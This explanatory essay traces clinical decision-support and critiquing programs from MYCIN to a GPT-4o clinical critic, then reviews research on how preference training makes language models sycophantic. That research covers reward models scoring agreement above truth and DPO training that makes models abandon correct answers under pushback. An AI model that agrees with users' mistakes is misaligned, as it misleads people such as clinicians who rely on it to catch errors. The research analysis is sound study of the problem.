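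The system offered three types of explanation. A trace shows the steps that led to the conclusion, a justification gives the reason for a step, and a strategy explanation describes the overall plan. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. A trace would show that the patient was six and that the program had applied the rule. A justification would add that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A strategy explanation might describe how the program first lists drugs that could work and then removes those that are unsafe for the patient.

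Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification was the most effective type. MYCIN did poorly by this standard, because its WHY and HOW commands mostly produced traces of its reasoning. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's builders write that a major cause of inadequate answers was that the system lacked the reasons behind its rules. They thought this was especially serious in teaching, because students couldn't be expected to already know why a rule held.

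The experiment had only 20 participants and used a simulated system, so it can't settle how doctors would behave. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are a matter of judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify, which describes much of medicine. But if users can't easily check a conclusion, a good justification might also persuade them to accept a bad one. Ye and Johnson measured the auditors' acceptance of the system's conclusions, not whether their judgments improved.

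A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that justifications mattered most. Including them improved users' opinions of a system in general, even of how easy it was to use. The dissertation found differences between explanations that appeared automatically and those that users had to request, as MYCIN's doctors did by typing WHY. It suggested that having to press a single key might affect whether people looked at an explanation.

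*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, an experiment published in January 2026, compared experts and students using a system that gave more or less explanation. The effect of explanation on a physiological measure of acceptance fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.070, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The experiment had few participants, so the result neither confirms an effect nor rules one out.

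In *Acceptance of a digital therapy recommender system for psoriasis*, dermatologists named the barriers to using a program that recommends treatments. The most common, at 47.4%, was that it took too much time. Fewer said that they didn't understand how it arrived at its recommendations (27.6%) or that they lacked confidence that it worked correctly (14.5%). Explanations may therefore make advice more acceptable to doctors who read them, but do little to persuade doctors to use a program that slows them down, which is roughly what MYCIN's builders had feared.

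### What builders assumed about their users

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied artificial intelligence researchers at work, thought that builders knew too little about the people they were building for. According to *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System* (Forsythe, 1995), an acceptable explanation system had to be able to hold a dialogue with its users and had to tell them what they needed to know. Builders had made much more progress on the first requirement than on the second. They were still producing systems that could answer questions, but they had not systematically investigated what people wanted to ask.

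Forsythe's remedy was ethnography, the anthropologist's method of observing people in their own surroundings. She used it in a project to build a system that would explain migraine to patients. The team watched doctors give explanations in clinics and interviewed doctors and people with migraine. This led the team to rethink some basic assumptions about the design. Forsythe concluded that explanation systems should include more kinds of knowledge than builders usually put in them.

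MYCIN's early history supports much of this criticism. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the WHY command began as a debugging tool. Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule under consideration in LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English translation would give doctors a partial justification of each question the program asked. Randall Davis later added HOW and developed RULE into WHY, which gave doctors a more readable version of what the programmer had needed to see.

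The builders recall that doctors' need for explanations seemed "immediately intuitive" to them, and say that the survey confirmed this almost ten years later. They put the number of doctors at 200, although the published analysis covers 146. The survey confirmed only that doctors wanted a program to explain its decisions. The item did not specify what an explanation should contain, so it couldn't show that a display of rules would satisfy them.

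The Stanford group eventually recognized part of the problem. When they reviewed MYCIN's inadequate replies, they found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew or what had come up earlier. Teach later ran an experiment on how doctors explain their reasoning to one another. Forsythe's criticism therefore fits MYCIN's original design better than the group's later research.

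### What doctors asked for in 2026

For *Optimizing antimicrobial stewardship in urology*, Engel-Dettmers, Braakman-Jansen and colleagues (2026) held two focus groups with a total of six urologists and trainees at a Dutch teaching hospital. The doctors discussed what they would need from a program that, like MYCIN, advised on antibiotics, in this case for urinary tract infections. In the second session, the researchers showed them three existing tools to prompt discussion.

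The doctors wanted a program to show how it had arrived at its advice, so that they could judge whether the advice was valid, and they wanted to make the final decision themselves. One urologist said that "advice should always leave a choice", because a patient might have mentioned the day before that a drug made him feel sick, and the program might have no record of it. This argument for leaving the final decision to doctors doesn't depend on their pride, because they may have information that the program lacks.

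The doctors did not ask for a program that agreed with them. The same urologist wanted it to be "not too easy" to pick a third-choice drug when the first choice was available. Another admitted that urologists treat many infections without being experts in them. The researchers' requirements also include a record of the program's advice and whether the doctor followed it. One participant accepted that a doctor who ignored clear advice would have to be able to justify it. In the drug case, these doctors would presumably want the program to recommend drug A, show them the laboratory result and let them overrule the recommendation at their own risk.

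Six doctors from one hospital can't represent the profession, and Engel-Dettmers and colleagues don't claim that they do. But unlike the doctors of 1980, these doctors could describe their needs in their own words, and they still asked to see the reasoning and keep control over the decision. They also complained about having to close pop-up messages before they could look at the patient's file. MYCIN's builders would have recognized this demand for convenience.

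### From approval to design

Consultation systems did not learn from doctors' ratings, so someone had to read the ratings, decide what they meant and write a feature. Shortliffe and Clancey presented the six highest-rated demands as design considerations for the next decade of research. They pointed out that artificial intelligence researchers were already working on four of them: explanation, a program's understanding of its own knowledge, learning from experts and common sense. They took this as a sign of their field's importance to building systems that doctors would accept. A maker of portable computers could have started with the second item on the same list.

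The builders could also respond to complaints, as they did when ONCOCIN's users objected to justifying trivial changes of dose. They could misinterpret what doctors wanted, and the ratings showing that doctors wanted explanations did not establish that they would reject dogmatic advice. But doctors' approval could affect the advice only after a builder decided what doctors wanted and wrote a rule, which other people could read and object to. When an assistant is trained with a reward model, raters' preferences change its answers without anyone first having to decide and say what the raters wanted.

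## Programs that criticised the user's own plan

Even after ONCOCIN stopped prompting doctors about trivial dose changes, a doctor who really disagreed with its recommendation still had to enter a different treatment and justify it, which doctors found annoying. *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans*, by Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe (1983), described a version of ONCOCIN that reversed the order. The doctor entered a plan first, and the program then commented on it. A consultation system that works this way is called a critiquing system.

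### How ONCOCIN compared two plans

Gertner (1996) describes ONCOCIN's steps in *Critiquing*, a dissertation about a later program of the same kind. ONCOCIN first worked out a treatment from its rules, as before, but did not display it. It then prompted the doctor for a plan and arranged it as a hierarchy, with broad decisions at the top and details such as doses at the bottom. A new part of the program, the hierarchical plan analyser, compared the two plans from the top down and listed the clinically important differences.

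The doctor could ask about any difference on the list, and the program would display, in English, the rule behind its own choice. It then added the facts that supported the rule to the list, so the doctor could ask about those too. At the end, the doctor chose the treatment and no longer had to justify overriding the program.

Suppose that the program and the doctor have each planned a treatment with two drugs:

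| Decision | Program's plan | Doctor's plan | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now or wait | Treat now | Treat now | No difference |
| First drug | A | B | Listed for discussion |
| Dose of first drug | 100 mg | 60 mg | Not compared |
| Second drug | C | C | No difference |
| Dose of second drug | 40 mg | 42 mg | Too small to list |

The doctor's plan and the program's plan differ in one drug and two doses, but the program shows only that it chose drug A where the doctor chose drug B. It leaves out the doses because comparing 100 mg of one drug with 60 mg of another would be meaningless, and a 2 mg difference in drug C has no clinical effect. If the doctor asks why the program chose A, it might display a rule that excludes B for patients with a certain test result. The doctor can then keep B or switch to A, and only after a switch would it make sense to compare the two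 plans' doses of that drug.

Gertner points out that doctors had to get the critique from the program one item at a time, which was awkward and slow. That might be acceptable before a planned course of chemotherapy, but not while a patient was bleeding.

### Why ATTENDING did not tell doctors what to do

ATTENDING, Perry Miller's program for anaesthesia, was the first to be called a critiquing system. An anaesthetist entered a plan for a patient about to have surgery. The program assessed the plan and looked for better alternatives, using a network in which broad choices led to narrower ones and each choice was linked to its risks for patients with particular medical problems. It then produced a prose critique that discussed the plan's risks and confirmed the decisions it had found acceptable.

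Often every option carries some risk. For example, a patient who has just eaten and whose blood clots poorly may inhale food from the stomach under general anaesthesia. A spinal injection reduces that risk but may cause bleeding around the spinal cord. Two competent anaesthetists could weigh these dangers differently, and a critique can explain the risks of either plan without declaring one the only correct answer.

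In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) claimed that critiquing a doctor's plan had social, medical and medicolegal advantages over programs that imitate a doctor's decision-making and so end up "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". The social advantage concerned doctors' willingness to use the program. Gertner explains that a doctor who keeps receiving solutions she disagrees with may become frustrated and stop using the program. Critiquing lets her start from her own approach.

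Criticising a doctor's own plan had a medical advantage because good practice varies. An anaesthetist's choice may reflect long experience with one technique, or something about the patient that is hard to express in a program's knowledge base. A generally good recommendation may therefore not be the best one for that doctor and patient. Gertner adds that less confident doctors may follow a recommendation too literally, without first evaluating it. Having to propose a plan makes them think about the case before they see the program's opinion.

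The medicolegal advantage is clearest when a patient is harmed. If a program recommended drug A and the doctor gave drug B, a lawyer could present the recommendation as the standard that the doctor failed to meet. The doctors in the Stanford survey gave their lowest rating to the idea of a program setting that standard. If the program only discusses risks, the doctor is responsible for the plan from the start. The protection is incomplete because a doctor who ignores a written warning about drug B leaves much the same evidence.

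Miller described these advantages as potential. He was then using ATTENDING experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents, so he could not yet show that practising doctors would accept criticism more readily than recommendations.

### Which kinds of deference increased

Critiquing made programs more deferential to the user's authority, but by less than the change of format suggests. Doctors using ONCOCIN had the final say both before and after it switched to critiquing. The switch made it easier to overrule the program, because they could do so without typing an explanation.

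Deference in manner increased more clearly. Irandoust (2006) writes in *Critiquing systems for decision support* that designers don't want users to take a critique as a sermon or a challenge to their authority. Hagglund (1993) advises in *Introducing expert critiquing systems* that critiquing may be preferable even when a program could produce the right answer itself, because users are more likely to accept critiquing. Designers who followed that advice chose a humbler presentation to win users' approval, although a critiquing system is usually harder to build because it needs enough knowledge to comment on many possible plans as well as to find a good one.

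ONCOCIN completed its own plan before asking for the doctor's, so a doctor's preference for drug B could not turn a recommendation for A into one for B. Hagglund calls this approach differential, because the program compares the user's plan with a standard solution. An analytical critic assesses the user's plan directly and may never produce its own, but it can still apply a standard that the user doesn't influence. For example, one of ATTENDING's successors, which dealt with patients on ventilators, derived treatment goals from the description of the patient and then checked how well the doctor's plan met them.

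The test that changes only the user's opinion therefore has to be modified for a critic. A critic's comments have to change with the plan they address, but it should apply the same standard to every plan. In the drug case, a critic with a fixed standard would find fault with a plan to use B, which the bacterium resists, and approve a plan to use A. A critic that approved both would be deferring in content. The test works only when one plan is clearly worse, because a critic should approve both plans if the drugs are equally good.

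A program could leave the decision to the doctor without correcting fewer mistakes. Gertner argues that a program that only recommends can't help a doctor further once she rejects its plan. A program that critiques can respond to her own plan and explain what is wrong with it.

### Disagreements the program did not mention

ONCOCIN formed its plan independently of the doctor's, but its critique left out any difference that the designers considered insignificant. Suppose the program calculates a dose of 100 mg and ignores differences of up to 10%. If one doctor enters 108 mg and another enters 93 mg for an identical patient, neither will receive a comment, and both may conclude that the program agrees with them. If users complain about fussy comments and the designers widen the range to 25%, a doctor who enters 120 mg will receive no comment either. The wider range moves the program's advice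 towards the doctor's own view, even though its calculation hasn't changed.

This is deference in content, and designers chose it. Whether it does harm depends on the size of the range and the reason for it. A range that covers only clinically trivial differences does the patient no harm and may even help, because a doctor who has to read many trivial comments may miss an important one. A range that designers widened because doctors disliked correction would be closer to sycophancy. The program would behave the same way in both cases, so a reader would have to look for the designers' reasons in their records.

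The first version of TraumAID, a program for treating gunshot and stab wounds, ran on a laptop in the emergency room of the Medical College of Pennsylvania and displayed a complete plan for each patient. Doctors reasonably objected to having to see the whole plan, because much of it matched what they already intended to do and they couldn't easily tell which parts should make them reconsider. Gertner concluded that the program was giving them both too much information and too little.

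Her answer was TraumaTIQ, a critic that worked from the doctor's orders. A nurse typed in each order, and the program inferred what the doctor was trying to achieve. It compared the orders with TraumAID's plan and gave each discrepancy a penalty based on its likely harm. Depending on the penalty, it issued a warning, noted the discrepancy for information or ignored it. It also delayed comments about missing steps, in case the doctor was about to order them, unless the steps were extremely urgent. Staff had to order major procedures before carrying them out, so there was often time to cancel a mistake.

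The penalties were severe. When Gertner added them up for each patient, some totals exceeded the penalty for a patient's death. She explained that many of the errors overlapped, so their penalties should not simply be added. The rules about what to mention limited TraumaTIQ's criticism, and its designers could make it criticise more or less without changing how it evaluated the doctor's plan.

### Did the critics correct mistakes?

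The strongest early result comes from blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in patients' blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no computer support. Across four test cases, those who used the system reached the wrong answer significantly less often (p < 0.000005). This is good evidence that the system corrected people, but it doesn't show that criticism works better than a direct recommendation, because the other group received neither.

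The evaluation of TraumaTIQ used past cases, so it tested the comments and not their effect on doctors. In a blinded comparison, three trauma experts judged the care patients had actually received against the plans TraumAID would have produced, and they preferred TraumAID's plans overall. *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma* (Gertner, Webber and colleagues, 1997) also describes this comparison. Gertner then ran TraumaTIQ on the records of 97 cases and checked whether it found the errors the experts had noted. It made 48.3% of the comments that only one expert had made and 70.27% of those that at least two had made.

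TraumaTIQ was therefore better at finding errors that experts agreed on, but it missed almost 30% of them, so a doctor who took the absence of a comment as approval would sometimes have been wrong. The experts were an imperfect standard. Their main task was to rate the plans, and they sometimes gave a plan a low rating without noting any error. They also disagreed a great deal, and most errors were noted by only one of them. TraumaTIQ's highest penalty in a case helped predict all three experts' ratings, though it explained little of the variation.

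Other critics also missed errors. HyperCritic, built by Johan van der Lei in the Netherlands, commented on the treatment of high blood pressure using patients' computerised records. Van der Lei compared its comments with those of eight doctors who had read the same records. By Gertner's account, HyperCritic made fewer criticisms than the doctors and missed several kinds of problem entirely, but the comments it did make agreed well with theirs. The program could comment only on problems that its knowledge covered, and it had not been built to spare anyone's feelings, so its omissions do not point to deference.

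A correct comment helps only if the doctor acts on it. In *Computed Critiquing Integrated into Daily Clinical Practice Affects Physicians' Behavior*, the Dutch researchers Kuilboer, van Wijk and colleagues (2006) tested AsthmaCritic, a program that compared the records of patients with asthma and chronic lung disease with national guidelines. Their randomised trial included 40 general practitioners, who all had the guidelines, but only some had the program. The program changed how doctors monitored their patients and, to a lesser extent, how they treated them. Doctors may have been more willing to add a measurement than to give up a treatment they had chosen, or their monitoring may have had more room for improvement.

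Gertner describes a paradox that all such programs face. Doctors may be reluctant to follow a program until someone shows that it improves their decisions, but no one can show this unless doctors follow it.

### A critic built on a language model

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has since built a critic around a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, describe its development in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to request comments. They did so in about 60% of visits, and an internal audit found many cases in which they had not acted on correct and useful feedback.

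Penda's second version, AI Consult, runs in the background and checks the clinician's notes each time the clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears on the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

Criticism was easier for clinicians to accept before they had told the patient their plan. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back was uncomfortable.

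The designers also had to decide how much to criticise. At first, red alerts appeared too often because clinicians had left out parts of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say that these alerts were "not unreasonable", but acting on all of them would have meant changing too much about how the clinics worked. To keep clinicians from ignoring the other alerts, Penda chose a more lenient threshold for missing history and kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure.

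The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors reviewed visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14, but more than four-fifths of the errors remained. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so the software alone doesn't explain the whole effect. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

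During the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool initially received a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving their own practice. The clinicians may also have learned what to write down to avoid an alert.

AI Consult lacks ONCOCIN's safeguard of a withheld plan. When it reviews a diagnosis or prescription, its model receives the clinician's decision along with the facts of the case, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. The model's instructions include clinical guidelines and examples of problems to flag, which should help it disagree. But Penda doesn't make the model reach its own diagnosis before showing it the clinician's. If the clinician's confidence led the model to accept a mistaken diagnosis, the clinician would see the same green tick as for a correct one.

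## How training on approval can produce agreement

A language model could learn to accept a clinician's mistaken diagnosis without anyone telling it to. During preference training, it can learn a habit of agreeing along with the other traits that preferred answers share. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, all of which concern deference in the content of the model's answers.

### What the raters preferred

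The best-known explanation is that people reward agreement, so models learn to agree. Much of the early evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed that five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, adjusted their answers to suit the user. They then looked for a cause in a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers.

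The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the crowdworkers' choice from the features:

P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more of it and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the two answers are equal on every feature, the total is zero and the probability is 50%.

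The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, but between two equally truthful answers they tended to pick the one that agreed with the user.

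Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would score agreement above truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three kinds of reply to a user who stated one: a bare correction that said little more than "I don't think that's right," a correction with reasons, and a sycophantic reply that argued persuasively that the user was correct. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from human judgments. It scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with reasons highest, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

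Five crowdworkers then chose between the explained correction and the sycophantic reply for each misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks because it comes from comparing a full paragraph with a single line. A reward model that gave higher scores to detailed answers would produce much the same result. The sycophantic replies were also unusually good, because the researchers had prompted a model to deceive people subtly and kept the best of 4,096 attempts.

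A preference for agreement may explain little of the crowdworkers' choices. They were told not to look anything up, and the hardest misconceptions included the claim that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. Someone who chose the reply defending that claim may have believed it. The crowdworkers also weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions, so the replies weren't flattering them. The experiment is good evidence that non-experts sometimes reward persuasive errors, but weaker evidence that they reward agreement for its own sake.

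Anthropic asked crowdworkers to compare two answers at a time and choose the more helpful one. Nobody in this process decided that an assistant should endorse false beliefs. Researchers saw the preference for agreement only when they analysed thousands of these choices together.

### How strong the preference is

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied the same question using three datasets. Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so they used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. The model also rated how far each answer went along with the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

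| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's) | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

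Ties were the most common result everywhere, and the preference for agreement was small. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Where the user was wrong, the datasets differed. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured answers that pushed back, by 2.3 points.

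Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these results weaken the claim that annotators generally prefer agreement. They suggest that the way each project collected judgments matters. A Chatbot Arena user may pick whichever answer is more pleasing, while a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more carefully about values. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

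Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that training could produce sycophancy even when every rater judges correctly. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly reward answers that agree with them, and a model may learn that agreement in general earns reward. The researchers examined the judgments without training models on them, so they couldn't say how often this happens.

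### How optimisation magnifies a small preference

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on a model. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens for a common form of preference training, which tries to raise the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The starting model here is the model just before preference training, which has usually been through SFT already. A number called β sets the balance between the two aims, and a larger β means more optimisation pressure. If training strikes the best possible balance, each answer's probability changes as follows:

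new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with high rewards become more common and the others less common. The advantage of high-reward answers grows exponentially with β.

Suppose a doctor tells an assistant that drug B will work, although the bacterium resists it. In the starting model, 30% of answers agree with the doctor and 70% correct the mistake. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correcting answer 0.8. With β = 1, the multipliers are exp(1.0) = 2.72 and exp(0.8) = 2.23, so the share of agreeing answers becomes:

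(0.30 × 2.72) ÷ (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70 × 2.23) = 0.34

The table repeats the calculation for stronger pressure, and for a reward model that gives the higher score to corrections.

| Rewards | Starting share that agrees | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing 1.0, correcting 0.8 | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| Agreeing 0.8, correcting 1.0 | 30% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

Strong optimisation favours whichever kind of answer scores higher. When agreement scores 0.2 higher than correction, bad answers go from a minority to a majority, and when correction leads by the same amount, they nearly disappear.

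Real reward models give different scores to different agreeing answers. Agreement then becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Under weak pressure (small β), this depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure (large β), a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose 30% of answers agree before training and each gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten correcting answers get 0 and the tenth gets 2. Agreement rises to about 42% at β = 1 but falls to about 3% at β = 5. A developer who tested only light training in this example would wrongly expect heavy training to increase agreement.

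The starting model matters too, because the size of the change depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that agreed before training. If only 1% of answers had agreed with the doctor, the same rewards would raise the share to less than 3% at β = 5. If none had agreed, the share would stay at zero. In this theory, preference training can strengthen a habit of agreeing but can't create one, which is compatible with Yang and colleagues' view that most of the habit comes from earlier stages.

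### From a rater's choice to a reward

Developers fit rewards to raters' choices between pairs of answers, usually assuming that the larger the difference in reward, the more often raters will prefer the answer with the higher reward. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can give either kind a higher average reward than the other. Shapira and colleagues show that, under this assumption, agreeing answers have a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing them over correcting answers is above zero.

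Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction, because a few errors that raters reject almost every time can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of choosing it are +0.41 in the ordinary pairs and −4.6 in the absurd one, so they average slightly below zero and the reward favours correction on average.

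Some raters may choose agreeing answers because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in training the GPT-4o update of April 2025 came from users rating answers to their own questions. If the conjecture is right, using independent raters would reduce agreement.

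Their theory also assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of scores, and that training finds the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and make errors, and a model in training can exploit those errors in ways the formula doesn't predict. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which raters favour agreement by the paper's measure, but the best-fitting reward favours correction because the raters' choices don't fit the assumed pattern. The theory is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

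### Reward gaps in practice

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added either a user's mistaken guess or the challenge "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that took the user's side and 64 that kept to the facts. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

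The proportion was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not by itself fix the problem. Shapira and colleagues also compared one model before and after training against a reward, and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterward.

Style may explain part of the gap. In one example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise. The agreeing answer begins "Yes, you're basically right" and the correcting one begins "Actually, the correct answer is No." A reward model that rewarded an encouraging tone would favour the first answer regardless of the facts, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The cause of the gap matters to developers because friendlier corrections might close it.

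On most prompts the reward favoured correction, which helps explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues had reported in 2023. When they used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often as the number of candidates grew. During Claude 2's training, however, repeated mistakes became more common, as did feedback that matched the user's taste. The same reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompts and the answers available.

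The researchers also tested how well this reward model could filter out sycophantic answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For each of the hardest misconceptions, they drew 4,096 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. About 75% of these were still sycophantic. A perfect judge that always preferred the truth would have left about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic answer highest when a truthful one was available.

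### A penalty for agreement

If agreement earns too much reward, a developer can subtract some. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common:

penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, the penalty is zero, because training is already reducing agreement. In the drug example with β = 5, the penalty is (1 ÷ 5) × ln(148.4 ÷ 54.6) = 0.2, which equals the reward advantage of agreeing answers. Subtracting it lowers their reward from 1.0 to 0.8, and 30% of answers still agree with the doctor after training.

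The penalty therefore prevents agreement from increasing but doesn't remove the agreement that was already there. A larger penalty would reduce agreement more, but it would also move the model further from the behavior that the rest of the reward encourages. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the outcome of training as little as possible while meeting the constraint.

To use the penalty, a developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising all agreement would also punish the assistant for confirming that a doctor is right. The developer must also detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief or an answer endorses it weakly. A model under strong optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman,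 who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when selecting among answers.

A penalty also makes the developer responsible for the agreement that remains. Nobody has chosen the gap before anyone measures it, but a developer who measures it and decides how much to subtract is also deciding how much agreement to leave in place.

### When another model does the judging

Developers can replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against a rubric, a set of written criteria. This removes the raters' biases, but the rubric can introduce new ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the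 user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against rubrics for 20 values. For each value, they trained one version on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions and 37.9% for a version trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the paired versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and almost 3 after 1,000. This growth is expected if the reward favours inappropriate agreement and optimisation pressure is building up.

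The effect was modest, even though the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often rubrics do so in commercial training.

In this case the agreement was a by-product of a trait someone chose. A developer who asks for social harmony probably wants the assistant to be considerate and may not want it to confirm errors. But the instruction to avoid correcting the user was written in plain English, unlike a preference spread over thousands of ratings. A developer who read the rubric before training could have removed that instruction, much as a doctor reading MYCIN's rules could have objected to one of them.

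### Agreement from neutral data

A model can also learn to give in to users from data that contains almost no examples of giving in and doesn't reward agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found this in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data and the versions saved after each stage.

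The test for capitulation had two turns. The model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then objected with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Every model in the study had already answered the 1,000 test questions correctly, so any changed answer was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 changed its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after the next stage, DPO.

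For about half of OLMo 3's pairs of chosen and rejected answers, the developers had a strong model, Qwen3-32B, write the chosen answer and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer. No person or model compared the two. The method relies on delta learning, the idea that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two other models. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by a pool of models.

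Under the same objections, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Blank and colleagues suspected that OLMo 3 had learned this difference between the two models along with the difference in quality.

The mathematics of DPO suggests how. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is:

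reward for an answer = ln(probability that the chosen model writes it ÷ probability that the rejected model writes it)

An answer scores well if it is more typical of Qwen3-32B than of Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B capitulates much more often, so a model that learns this reward in general will tend to capitulate more, even if no user objects in the training data. As a rough measure of the effect, Blank and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' capitulation rates.

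They then trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 from the SFT stage, using answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the resulting models capitulated (R² = 0.76). The table shows some of the pairs, with each model's own capitulation rate in brackets.

| Wrote the chosen answers | Wrote the rejected answers | Ratio of rates | Trained model's rate (12.5% before) |
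|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | about 9 | 36.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

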